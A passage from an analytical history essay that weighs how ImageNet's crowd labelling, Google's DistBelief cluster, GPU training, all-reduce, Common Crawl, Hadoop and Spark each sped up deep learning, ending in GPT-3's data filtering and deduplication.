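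When Li started work on ImageNet at Princeton, datasets of labelled photographs were small. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that even in 2010 the leading contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images. Li wanted tens of millions of images, covering most of the nouns in English. Few of her colleagues thought existing programs could make use of so many. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Her categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. She heard about it from Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent two decades helping to build it, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*.

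Collecting the pictures was the easy part. A project poster by the ImageNet team lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as the sources. A program searched for each category using all its WordNet synonyms, then added broader words to the search terms ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the search in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category.

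Tools like MapReduce helped indirectly at this stage, because Google used MapReduce to build its search index. But Google had indexed the web without it, and the team had three other sources of pictures, so losing MapReduce would barely have reduced the supply.

Most of the candidate images were wrong, so somebody had to look at every one. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) puts the accuracy of image searches at about 10%. Li's slides give an average of 26% for mammals, ranging from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

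The team first tried using undergraduates, then programs that did part of the sorting. In *Where have we been?*, slides from a 2017 talk, Li and Deng explain that they gave up on the programs because a dataset made by machine can only be as good as the best algorithms of its time. The third attempt, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, succeeded. According to Turing Post, a graduate student had asked Li in a hallway whether she had heard of the website, where clients post small tasks and people anywhere in the world do them for pay.

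Each task page showed workers a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and they clicked on the ones that matched. Several workers judged each picture independently. To decide how many votes each category needed, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of its pictures, then estimated how likely a picture was to match given the votes it received. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. A separate group of people checked the finished collection and found that 99.7% of the labels were right.

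ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million by that December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries sorted through more than 160 million candidate images. If each candidate received three votes, and workers checked 50 pictures a minute, which was ImageNet's average, the job took about 160,000 hours, or a little over three hours per person. Checking pictures, like counting words, can be divided entirely into independent tasks, so thousands of strangers could share the work.

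Mechanical Turk can fairly be counted as cloud infrastructure, although it rents out people's time. KubeDojo's *The Human API*, an unsigned online history, says that Amazon launched it in 2005 as a web service that programmers could call from their own software. In a speech the following year, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos grouped it with the company's rented storage and computers. But Mechanical Turk was already five years old in 2010, when Byrnes's period begins, and the team had most of its labels by April of that year. The case therefore supports only the wider claim, about infrastructure from the whole decade.

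### From nineteen years to seven months

Li's slides contain an estimate of how long the labelling would have taken without a crowd. The plan was to have 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, and to check every candidate about three times. A person who looks at two pictures a second would need

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds,

which is about 19 years. The moral, according to the slides, was that "no graduate students would want to do this project!"

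This estimate is for the whole of ImageNet as Li first imagined it, but AlexNet needed only the contest's 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Checking each of those images three times at the same speed would take 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days without a break. Someone also has to check the rejects, so if only one candidate in ten is right, the job would take ten times as long, or about seven months. Li's figure of 10,000 candidates per category gives a similar total of a little under six months for the 1,000 categories.

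| What people have to check, three times each | Judgements | Nonstop work at 2 a second | Nonstop work at 50 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet as first planned | 1.2 billion | 19 years | 46 years |
| Contest images only | 3.6 million | 21 days | 50 days |
| Contest images and nine rejects for each | 36 million | 7 months | 16 months |

A rate of two pictures a second leaves no time to read the definition, wait for a page to load, hesitate over a Burmese cat or take a break. The last column uses the average speed of ImageNet's workers, which was less than half as fast. Even that may be too fast for tired people. In a later experiment, workers who set their own pace took 1.7 seconds to decide whether a picture showed a barking dog, which is about 35 pictures a minute.

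The table also covers only the workers who labelled images. Other people had to write the task pages, catch workers who had not read the instructions and settle disputed categories. Some labelling would have been wasted too, because many categories never yield enough good pictures. When the project published its first 3.2 million images, about a fifth of the categories had very few.

Other simplifications make the estimate too high. If 26% of candidate pictures are correct, as with mammals, the number to check falls by more than half. Many pictures also need fewer than three votes. A single vote against a picture in the "cat" category, for example, left only a 7% chance that it showed a cat.

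At 50 pictures a minute, the 36 million judgements in the last row would take 12,000 hours, the work of six people employed full time for a year. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, this would cost $120,000. That is a lot for a young professor whose project, according to Turing Post, had failed to win federal grants, but it is not unusual for a research project.

### What Li's team could have done instead

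Paid students are the most obvious substitute for Mechanical Turk. Russakovsky and colleagues write that with more than a million images it was "no longer feasible" for a small group of annotators to do the work, as they had for earlier datasets. That is true of a handful of researchers labelling in their spare time, but thirty students working ten hours a week would finish 12,000 hours of work in 40 weeks. The undergraduates in Li's first attempt faced a task more than thirty times larger. Without Mechanical Turk, it would have been sensible to shrink Li's plan to about the size of the contest dataset, which is all that most later researchers used.

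AlexNet would have won easily without the millions of extra labels that only a very large crowd could have supplied. The winning entry, which had an error rate of 15.3%, averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest images gave an error rate of 16.4%, and a single one had 18.2%, both well below the runner-up's 26.2%. The extra labels therefore account for at most 1.1 points of AlexNet's 10.9-point lead, and part of that gain came from averaging more networks.

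Volunteers would have been cheaper but less reliable. LabelMe, a site where anyone could outline and name the objects in a photograph, had about 30,000 images when ImageNet appeared. The ESP game collected far more labels by making the work fun. Two players typed words for the same picture and tried to match each other. They labelled millions of images, but the public could download only 60,000 of them. Players in a hurry also tend to type "bird" rather than "sparrow", and a label such as "bank" might mean a river bank or a building. A lecture at Georgia Tech suggests that the game may have been "not fun enough". It compares the projects by what they offered people: nothing at LabelMe, fun in the ESP game and money on Mechanical Turk.

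Search results and tags from photo sites are free to use as labels, but they are often wrong. Tiny Images, a dataset from 2008, collected 80 million pictures by searching for every noun in WordNet, and nobody checked them. Deng and colleagues estimate that 10–25% were correct. They also found that checked pictures gave better results than unchecked ones in a simple test that labelled a new image by finding the most similar ones in the collection. A neural network can tolerate some wrong labels, but a contest also needs reliable labels for its test images. People could have checked the test images and only part of the rest.

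Neural networks were already getting the best results on some smaller datasets. In February 2012, Cireşan's group reached an error rate of 11.2% on a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten categories, where the previous best was 18.5%. AlexNet could not have learned from so few images, because a large network with too little data memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. This failure, called overfitting, was a serious problem for the Toronto researchers even with 1.2 million images. With a tenth as many, they would have had to build a smaller network, which might still have won, but by less.

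Some large datasets need almost no labelling. The Chinese characters came from 300 writers, who presumably wrote them from a list, so the right answers were known in advance. Photographs of whippets can't be labelled this way, but the Chinese character result shows that a neural network could beat its rivals on nearly a million examples without labels from Mechanical Turk.

If students had labelled the contest's images instead of Amazon's online workers, the work would probably have taken six months to a year longer. The images were ready in 2010, two years before AlexNet won. The Toronto group also relied on *dropout*, which it first described only in 2012. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, so that the rest cannot depend too heavily on one another. Without it, AlexNet overfitted badly. AlexNet might therefore still have won in 2012 if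 the images had come out in 2011, but its builders did most of their experiments on the 2010 images, so they would have had less time to practise. The likely delay is between nothing and a year, and a few months is a reasonable guess.

The delay might have been longer if Li had given up. Her budget was strained, her colleagues were sceptical, and two attempts had failed before the project succeeded with Mechanical Turk. No other group was then close to having a million checked photographs. But COCO appeared in 2014 with 328,000 images, so the delay might have been only two or three years before someone else built a large enough collection. Even that delay would have applied mainly to recognising everyday photographs, since Cireşan's networks were already reading traffic signs better than people could.

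## Google's DistBelief and the cheaper rival built on GPUs

While AlexNet's builders were training their network on two gaming cards, Google was using its DistBelief software to train much larger ones on a thousand ordinary servers. DistBelief is the clearest case of a web company using its datacentres to train neural networks, but it would be better evidence for Byrnes's claim if later systems had followed its approach. They mostly followed that of researchers at Stanford University and Nvidia, who in 2013 trained a similar network on three computers, using gaming cards and supercomputing parts.

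### How DistBelief trained a network

Google started its Brain project in 2011 to explore very large neural networks. Its engineers, including Jeff Dean, considered using MapReduce but found it "ill-suited for the iterative computations inherent in deep network training" (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, 2012). They instead wrote DistBelief, which divides the work in two ways.

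The first is to split one network among several machines. Each machine holds some of the neurons, and it sends a neuron's output to another machine only if a neuron there uses it. This works well for image networks in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the picture. Google's largest such network, with 1.7 billion parameters, ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. In a speech network with 42 million parameters, every neuron in a layer was connected to every neuron in the next. It ran only 2.2 times faster on eight machines, and adding more slowed it down.

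DistBelief also runs many copies of the network at once, each on its own share of the training examples. A separate group of machines, called the parameter server, stores the current parameters. Each copy repeats three steps:

1. It fetches the latest parameters from the server.
2. It computes a gradient from a batch of examples.
3. It sends the gradient to the server, which corrects the parameters immediately.

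If ten machines make up the server, each stores and corrects a tenth of the parameters.

The updates are *asynchronous*, so the copies never wait for each other and one slow copy doesn't hold up the rest. This suits a large shared cluster, where machines often slow down or fail. However, a copy may compute its gradient from parameters that other copies have since changed.

The one-parameter network described earlier shows the harm this can do. Its parameter *w* starts at 1 and should end at 3, and the first correction is +1.6. Suppose two copies fetch *w* = 1. Each sends a correction of +1.6, and the server applies both, so *w* goes to 2.6 and then to 4.2. If the second copy had waited for the first, it would have sent a much smaller correction and *w* would have reached 2.92.

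Google's engineers reduced the problem by training one copy of the model alone for a while before starting the others. They also used Adagrad, a method that shrinks the steps for parameters whose past gradients were large. They had little theory to show that asynchronous training was safe for deep networks, but it worked well in practice.

DistBelief did take one idea from MapReduce, Dean and Ghemawat's way of handling slow machines. In a second training method, it gives the last unfinished pieces of work to several copies of the model and uses whichever answer arrives first.

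### Cats and speech

DistBelief's most famous result is usually called the cat experiment. Quoc Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters for three days on unlabeled frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to compress each frame into a description from which it could rebuild the frame. The cluster had 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Five copies of the network ran on 845 of these machines, with each copy spread over 169.

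The researchers then looked for single neurons that responded to particular things. The best neuron for faces distinguished pictures with faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, while always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Other neurons responded to human bodies and to cats. Dean and Ng presented the work to the public in June 2012 in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*

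After further training with labels, the network correctly classified 15.8% of ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best. AlexNet correctly classified 32.6% with about 10,000 categories. Fewer categories make the test easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they aren't evidence that the thousand machines made Google's network more accurate.

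The speech result is better evidence that the cluster saved time. Dean and colleagues trained the 42-million-parameter network on 1.1 billion short pieces of audio, and the cluster reached the same accuracy as a single GPU in less than a tenth of the time. The fastest run used 200 copies of the network, because the aim was to finish as soon as possible "regardless of resource requirements". If the speed-up was tenfold, the GPU did as much useful work as 20 copies. The cluster used its machines inefficiently, but getting results sooner also lets a researcher try the next idea sooner.

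Google's engineers also had a good reason to doubt that GPUs would be enough. GPUs at the time typically had less than six gigabytes of memory, and they lost most of their speed advantage when a network didn't fit. DistBelief could train networks far larger than would fit in that memory.

### The same experiment on three machines

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, got around the memory limit by splitting a neural network across many cards. "COTS" stands for "commodity off-the-shelf". Each server held four GTX 680 cards, which Nvidia sold to gamers. InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers, connected the servers. The cards exchanged data through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard that supercomputer programmers had used since the 1990s.

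All the cards worked on the same batch of 96 pictures, each card handling one region of every picture. When a neuron needed inputs from a neighbouring region, MPI fetched them from the card that held them. The researchers also changed the network slightly so that blocks of neurons took their inputs from the same patch. This turned the main calculation into ordinary matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very well, and raised the speed of each card from about 300 billion operations a second to between 700 and 900 billion.

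| | Google | Stanford and Nvidia, smaller network | Stanford and Nvidia, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | About 2 days | About 3 days |
| Accuracy of best face neuron | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The training pictures were again 10 million images from YouTube. The larger network was over six times the size of the biggest that Google had reported, but it did slightly worse than the smaller one. Its best neuron for cats was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.0% in the smaller network, and its best neuron for human bodies was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 80.2%. Coates and colleagues had not yet found a design that made good use of the extra parameters. In 2013, researchers doing this kind of unlabelled learning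 had enough machines but did not know which networks to train on them.

The GPU system took almost nothing from big-data tools or the cloud, but the experiment came from Google. Coates and colleagues copied the design of the cat network and thank Le for helping them reproduce the results.

### A million dollars against twenty thousand

The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* puts the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and Stanford's at about $20,000, citing the magazine Wired. It also says "this cheap rig" trained the 11-billion-parameter network, which would mean the $20,000 covered all 16 servers. That can't be right, because a GTX 680 cost about $500 when it came out in 2012, so 64 of them would have cost $32,000 without the servers. Twelve cards would have cost $6,000, which makes $20,000 believable for the three-server system.

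Nvidia gave higher figures for both systems. According to SlashGear's *NVIDIA Talks Smarter Supercomputers For Better AI*, the company put Google's system at $5 million and 600 kilowatts, and three servers with twelve GPUs at $33,000 and 4 kilowatts. At that price per server, the 16-server cluster would have cost about $176,000. Nvidia was selling the cards, so it had an interest in making the difference look large, but on either set of figures the GPU system was at least 50 times cheaper to buy.

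However, Google didn't have to buy its servers for this experiment. If a cluster costs $1–5 million and lasts three years, three days of it cost roughly $3,000 to $14,000. Running it at 600 kilowatts for those three days also uses 43,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $3,000 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. One run therefore cost Google less than the three GPU servers would have. The cluster's main advantage was probably that a company that already had one could try an unlikely idea within days, without approving a purchase. For a group that planned to train networks every week for years, GPUs were much cheaper.

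### Eight seconds to send a gradient

Coates and colleagues also explain why they didn't put GPUs into a MapReduce cluster. There, each card would keep a full copy of the network, compute a gradient from its own examples and share that gradient with the other machines. The whole network would have to fit on one card, so they assume 250 million parameters. At four bytes each, these take up 1 gigabyte, or 8 gigabits. Sending them once over the cheap Ethernet of the time, which carried 1 gigabit a second, takes 8 seconds, while a card needs only milliseconds to compute the gradient for one picture.

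Suppose a card takes 5 milliseconds per picture and processes 100 pictures before each exchange of data, so it computes for half a second at a time. The table shows the share of its time it would spend computing if it sat idle during each exchange.

| Connection | Time to send 1 gigabyte | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gigabit Ethernet | 8 seconds | 6% |
| 25-gigabit Ethernet | 0.32 seconds | 61% |
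| 56-gigabit InfiniBand (Stanford) | 0.14 seconds | 78% |
| 400-gigabit connection | 0.02 seconds | 96% |

On the slowest connection, adding machines would barely have helped. Each card could process 10,000 pictures between exchanges instead of 100, which would keep it busy 86% of the time. But the neural network would then get a hundredth as many corrections from the same pictures, which usually makes it learn less well.

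This is mainly an argument against slow networks, and it would apply to any software that shared whole gradients over them. MapReduce would add start-up delays, and even Spark was slow. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) report in *TensorFlow* that one Spark-based system took 20 seconds to exchange updates among five machines.

DistBelief could manage with slower connections because it split each neural network across so many machines. A billion parameters spread over 169 machines come to about 24 megabytes per machine, which takes about 0.2 seconds to send at 1 gigabit a second. The machines also did arithmetic much more slowly than GPUs, so slow connections held them back less. Once GPUs made the arithmetic fast, the bottleneck became the connections between machines, which supercomputer builders had been working to speed up for decades.

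### What TensorFlow inherited

The idea of parameter servers came partly from big data. Abadi and colleagues (2016) trace them to software that sorted documents by topic, and say the design was inspired by key-value stores, simple databases that spread records over many machines. Web companies had developed these databases for their own sites. DistBelief applied the design to deep networks. Microsoft then used it in Project Adam, and it also spread to the open-source program MXNet.

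Google released DistBelief's successor, TensorFlow, as free software in November 2015. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the older system's limits shaped the new one. To try a new training method in DistBelief, researchers had to change the parameter server's C++ code, and most of them didn't normally use C++. TensorFlow represents the whole calculation, including the stored parameters and the rules for updating them, as one graph of connected operations. Users could therefore change any part of it from Python, and the same program could run on a phone or on hundreds of servers.

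The graph design, too, draws on data-processing systems such as MapReduce and Spark. Dean and Ghemawat had built such systems, and their teammates Michael Isard and Derek Murray had both worked on data-processing software at Microsoft. Without the big-data years, Google would have had fewer engineers with this experience. But Theano had already used a similar graph on single machines, so the basic idea had another source.

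### From parameter servers to all-reduce

By 2016 Google's own researchers had doubts about asynchronous training. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) trained an image network on 40 machines and found that by the time a gradient reached the server, other machines had already updated the parameters about 15 to 39 times on average, depending on the layer. To test the effect of such out-of-date gradients, they deliberately delayed the gradients in a small network trained to read handwritten digits. The error rate rose from 0.36% to 0.47% with an average delay of 20 updates, and to 0.79% with 50.

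The alternative is *synchronous* training, in which every machine computes its gradient from the same parameters and waits until the gradients have been combined before continuing. In the example with two copies, both would compute a correction of +1.6, the server would average them, and *w* would go to 2.6 instead of 4.2. But each step then has to wait for the slowest machine. With 100 machines, all but the last few gradients arrived within two seconds in most steps, but the longest wait was 310 seconds.

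Chen and colleagues therefore added a few spare machines and ignored the last gradients to arrive, much as MapReduce had dealt with slow machines. With 212 machines, synchronous training finished 18 hours sooner than asynchronous training and was about half a percentage point more accurate. With 53 machines, synchronous training took three hours longer.

Chen and colleagues still used parameter servers. A method from high-performance computing called *all-reduce* removes the need for them. The machines add up their gradients among themselves, and each ends up with the total. In the most popular version, the machines form a ring. Suppose machines A, B and C each have a gradient of three numbers. At every step, A sends one number to B, B sends one to C, and C sends one to A.

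| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, **12** | **5**, 5, 6 | 7, **13**, 9 |
| After step 2 | 1, **15**, 12 | 5, 5, **18** | **12**, 13, 9 |
| After step 3 | **12**, 15, 12 | 5, **15**, 18 | 12, 13, **18** |
| After step 4 | 12, 15, **18** | **12**, 15, 18 | 12, **15**, 18 |

In the first two steps, the receiving machine adds the incoming number to its own. Each machine then has one finished total, and the last two steps pass the totals around. The amount that each machine has to send is

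2*N*(*P* − 1) / *P*

where *N* is the size of the gradient and *P* is the number of machines. As the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks points out, this hardly depends on *P*. For a gradient of 1 gigabyte, each machine sends 1.8 gigabytes if there are ten machines and just under 2 gigabytes if there are a thousand. A single parameter server with a thousand copies to serve would have to receive a thousand gigabytes at every step and send out as much again. Dividing the server into many machines spreads this load, but the traffic can still clog the network.

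The method reached deep learning partly through the people behind the Stanford system. Adam Coates, Bryan Catanzaro and Andrew Ng moved to the Silicon Valley AI lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company, where, according to The Next Platform, they continued to borrow from supercomputing. Baidu trained its speech recogniser, described in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), synchronously with all-reduce, usually on eight GPUs. Another reason its developers avoided asynchronous updates was that a synchronous run gives the same result each time, so an unexpected difference was often a sign of a serious bug.

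In 2017 Baidu released its ring software. insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) describes the algorithm as well known in high-performance computing "but underused in deep learning", and reports that 40 GPUs trained a network 31 times faster than one.

At the taxi company Uber, Sergeev and Del Balso (2018) soon compared the two approaches in *Horovod*. They found that TensorFlow's parameter servers wasted nearly half the capacity of 128 GPUs. Their own program, Horovod, relied on the ring method and MPI and used 88% of the capacity, so training was about twice as fast. It was also easier to use. Some people had found TensorFlow's way of using several machines so difficult that they kept to a single GPU.

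Horovod achieved this over 25-gigabit Ethernet. Faster, supercomputer-style connections improved performance by only 3–4% for two of the image networks but by 30% for a third, which had many more parameters. So for networks of moderate size, the supercomputing algorithm mattered more than the special hardware.

Asynchronous training kept one advantage in rented or shared clusters, where other people's programs can slow a machine down. *Distributed Deep Learning Strategies For Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) warns that synchronous training becomes unacceptably slow in those clusters, but it also recommends avoiding asynchronous parameter servers where possible. The usual solution for large models has been to reserve the machines for one job.

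### Training in 2025 and 2026

Companies, including Google, still train their large models mainly in synchronous steps. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, describes synchronous training on the company's own chips, in several groups of 8,960 spread across more than one datacentre. In the same year, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on servers with eight GPUs each and a 400-gigabit connection for every GPU.

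No single chip can hold a trillion parameters, so developers put different layers, and often different parts of a layer, on different chips, as DistBelief and the Stanford system did in simpler forms. Each group of chips then processes different examples, and the groups combine their gradients.

Many systems also make each chip responsible for updating one slice of the parameters. Halfway through the ring procedure, each chip has the total gradient for its slice. It can update those parameters then, and in the second half the chips pass around the updated parameters instead of the gradient. This is similar to DistBelief's divided parameter server, except that the training chips do the server's work and wait for one another.

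Asynchronous updates have returned in reinforcement learning, which usually comes after a model has learned from text. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Some attempts take much longer than others, so developers often let one set of machines produce attempts with slightly old parameters while another set updates the network. The American company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way in 2025, on computers scattered around the world. Stale updates are a problem here, as they were in DistBelief, so developers limit how old the parameters may get.

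### What Google's cluster brought forward

Without the cluster, the cat experiment would probably have come six to eighteen months later. A first version of the paper appeared in December 2011, and Stanford's GPU version of the experiment followed in June 2013. Ng worked on both and had already trained networks on graphics cards in 2009, so without Google's machines he might well have returned to GPUs sooner. But Coates and colleagues already knew that the experiment would work, and without that knowledge they might have taken longer. The delay would have mattered little, since the image networks that won contests in the following years learned from labelled pictures.

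GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2014, is a more important result, and Google trained it with DistBelief on ordinary processors. But *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) roughly estimates that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it within a week. Later measurements support this. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) reports that GoogLeNet took 21 days to train on one GPU and 23.4 hours on 32, so four GPUs would have needed at least five days. Google's team also trained many variants, which would have taken more GPUs, but Google could easily have afforded them. It is therefore hard to believe that GoogLeNet would have arrived more than a few months later without DistBelief.

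Much the same is true of word2vec, Google's influential method for representing words as lists of numbers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that training on DistBelief commonly used a hundred or more copies of a model. But the researchers had designed word2vec to need little computation, and they soon released a version that ran on a single machine.

The cluster may have had more effect on Google itself. Abadi and colleagues reported in 2015 that more than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies had put neural networks trained with DistBelief into products such as Search, Maps and Translate. Brain's engineers could start in 2011, more than a year before AlexNet won, because they already had the machines. They also gained experience that they used later, and five of DistBelief's twelve authors helped write TensorFlow. Without the cluster, Google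 would still have noticed AlexNet, whose three authors it hired in 2013, but it might have committed to deep learning about a year later than it did.

Google wasted part of that lead, because having so many ordinary processors made it easy to keep using them. It was still training GoogLeNet on them two years after AlexNet. When engineers moved Inception, the family of networks that includes GoogLeNet, from DistBelief to TensorFlow, training became six times faster. Abadi and colleagues don't say how much of the speedup came from GPUs and how much from better software. TensorFlow users outside Google then inherited the parameter servers that Uber found so wasteful, although researchers had published the ring method in 2009.

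The cluster probably sped up deep learning as a whole by a few months at most. Most of that gain came from Google's early start and the engineers it trained, since other researchers could soon match the results on GPUs.

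## Common Crawl, Hadoop and Spark: web text for language models

By 2013, researchers outside Google could match its computing with a few graphics cards, but they had nothing like its copy of the web. Such a copy later became valuable for training language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of ordinary, unlabeled text. Many developers got that text from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its crawler runs on Hadoop, and OpenAI used Spark to prepare the pages for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which it later developed ChatGPT. Big-data tools contributed more directly to GPT-3 than to AlexNet or the cat experiment.

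### A copy of the web for outsiders

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007. He had co-founded an advertising company that Google bought, and then worked at Google for four years. Stefan Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, quotes him as worrying that Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Elbaz thought an open copy of the web was feasible because storage and bandwidth were getting cheaper and because of what Common Crawl (2011) called "the increasing ease of crunching big data". This is unusually direct support for Byrnes's claim, since better data tools were part of the reason Elbaz started Common Crawl.

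A crawler downloads pages, collects the links on them and adds the new addresses to a list for the next round. It also has to avoid overloading the sites it visits, so Common Crawl waits at least five seconds between requests to the same site, according to a talk by its main crawl engineer (Nagel, 2023, *Common Crawl*). Hadoop suits this work because it can group addresses by site, much as it groups identical words when counting them. One task then gets all the addresses for a site and can space out its requests without coordinating with other tasks.

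Common Crawl's engineer Ahad Rana wrote its first crawler. In 2013 the organisation replaced it with Nutch, a free program that also runs as a series of Hadoop jobs. According to Common Crawl (2014), Mike Cafarella and Doug Cutting started Nutch in 2002 to build a search engine, and by 2005 Nutch had its own version of MapReduce, which became the foundation of Hadoop.

The crawl needs little hardware. Nagel describes 20 cheap rented machines, each with two processor cores, that fetch about 3 billion pages in two weeks. That is about 2,500 pages a second, or 125 per machine. Keeping track of the addresses is harder, because the list has 25 billion entries and takes up 1.6 terabytes. Hadoop probably saved a one-engineer project a year or more of work on sorting such lists and recovering from failed machines.

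### Amazon's free hosting and an early surplus of text

Some accounts date Common Crawl's free hosting on Amazon to 2011 and others to 2012. The public could use the data on Amazon from 2011, but Amazon's free hosting began in January 2012. In November 2011, Common Crawl said that its data was on Amazon's storage service, open to anyone who rented Amazon's computers. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Foundation Providing Data For Search Researchers* (2011) called access free. A month later, Kelcey's *tokenising the visible english text of common crawl* (2011) noted that the files still carried a "requester pays" label, which charges users for downloads, though reading them from Amazon's own machines cost nothing. On 23 January 2012, Common Crawl (2012) announced that the data had joined Amazon's Public Data Sets, a programme that hosts data without charge, and that this saved the organisation money.

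Processing the data was already cheap. In *Answers to Recent Community Questions* (2011), Common Crawl estimated that a simple Hadoop job over the whole collection, about 40 terabytes, would take 100 small rented machines 16 hours and cost about $150.

In 2011, for a small personal project, Kelcey ran web pages from 2009 and 2010 through Hadoop and extracted 92 billion English sentences. Even at ten words per sentence, that is 920 billion words, more than the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3 nine years later. However, Kelcey had not yet removed near-duplicates, and much of the text must have been menus and advertisements.

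Researchers used Common Crawl for language work such as training word representations in 2014, but Common Crawl dates its central role in AI only from 2019, when Google used one of its crawls to train a language model called T5. The text had been available for years before anyone had the computing power and neural network designs to make full use of it. The crawls OpenAI used for GPT-3 dated from 2016 to 2019, so it could have had the same pages even if the lack of Hadoop had delayed Common Crawl's start by five years.

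### How OpenAI filtered the pages

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes in an appendix how OpenAI prepared GPT-3's data. The company started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3%.

OpenAI first used a classifier to score each page for quality. Spark split the page into words and assigned each word to a numbered slot using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any word into a seemingly random number. Counting the words in each slot produced a list of numbers that was the same length for every page. The classifier multiplied each count by a weight, added the results and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI set the weights by training the classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended.

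OpenAI did not simply keep every page above a certain score. It compared 1 minus the score with a random number, drawn so that the chance of keeping a page was

(2 − score)^−9

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

A few low-scoring pages got through on purpose, so that the model would also see text unlike Wikipedia or books.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

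The second step removed pages that were nearly identical to others, such as copies of one article with different menus around it. One way to measure the similarity of two texts is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of different words in both. "The black cat sat down" and "the black cat lay down" share four words out of six, so their similarity is 0.67. But a billion pages form 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly.

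MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each text with a short list of numbers. It numbers all the words at random, notes the lowest number in each text, and repeats this with new random numberings. Here are three of them for the two sentences:

| Word | First numbering | Second numbering | Third numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| black | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| cat | 5 | 3 | 6 |
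| sat | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| lay | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| down | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lowest in "the black cat sat down" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest in "the black cat lay down" | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two sentences have the same lowest number in two of the three numberings. In a random numbering, each of the six words is equally likely to be number 1, and the lowest numbers match only if that word is one of the four the sentences share. The chance of a match is therefore 4/6, which is also their similarity. Three numberings give only a rough estimate of the similarity, but a hundred give a good one.

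The program groups texts whose numbers agree and looks for duplicates only within each group, to avoid comparing every pair. Grouping texts this way is again the grouping step of MapReduce, so big-data tools do it well. Spark's version of the method is called MinHashLSH (LSH stands for locality-sensitive hashing). OpenAI used ten hashes, and removing duplicates shrank its datasets by 10% on average.

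Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give fuller settings for FineWeb, a large public collection of text made from Common Crawl. They compare runs of five words instead of single words, and use 112 hashes in 14 sets of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight hashes agree in at least one set. If their similarity is *s*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14

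which is 5% for pages that are half alike, 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. The method therefore catches almost all close copies and leaves most loosely related pages alone.

OpenAI also used Spark to check whether questions from its tests appeared in the training text. For GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, it had used Bloom filters, compact tables that can show only that an item has *probably* appeared before. Spark gave exact results, and the check revealed a bug that had left many test passages in the training data. By then retraining was too expensive. This use of Spark improved the evaluation of GPT-3 but could not have sped up its development.

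### Why some sources say 80% and others 60%

Accounts of GPT-3 often say that more than 80% of its training data came from Common Crawl, while others give 60%. Both figures come from the same table in Brown and colleagues' paper:

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of collection | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
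| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 13% | 16% |
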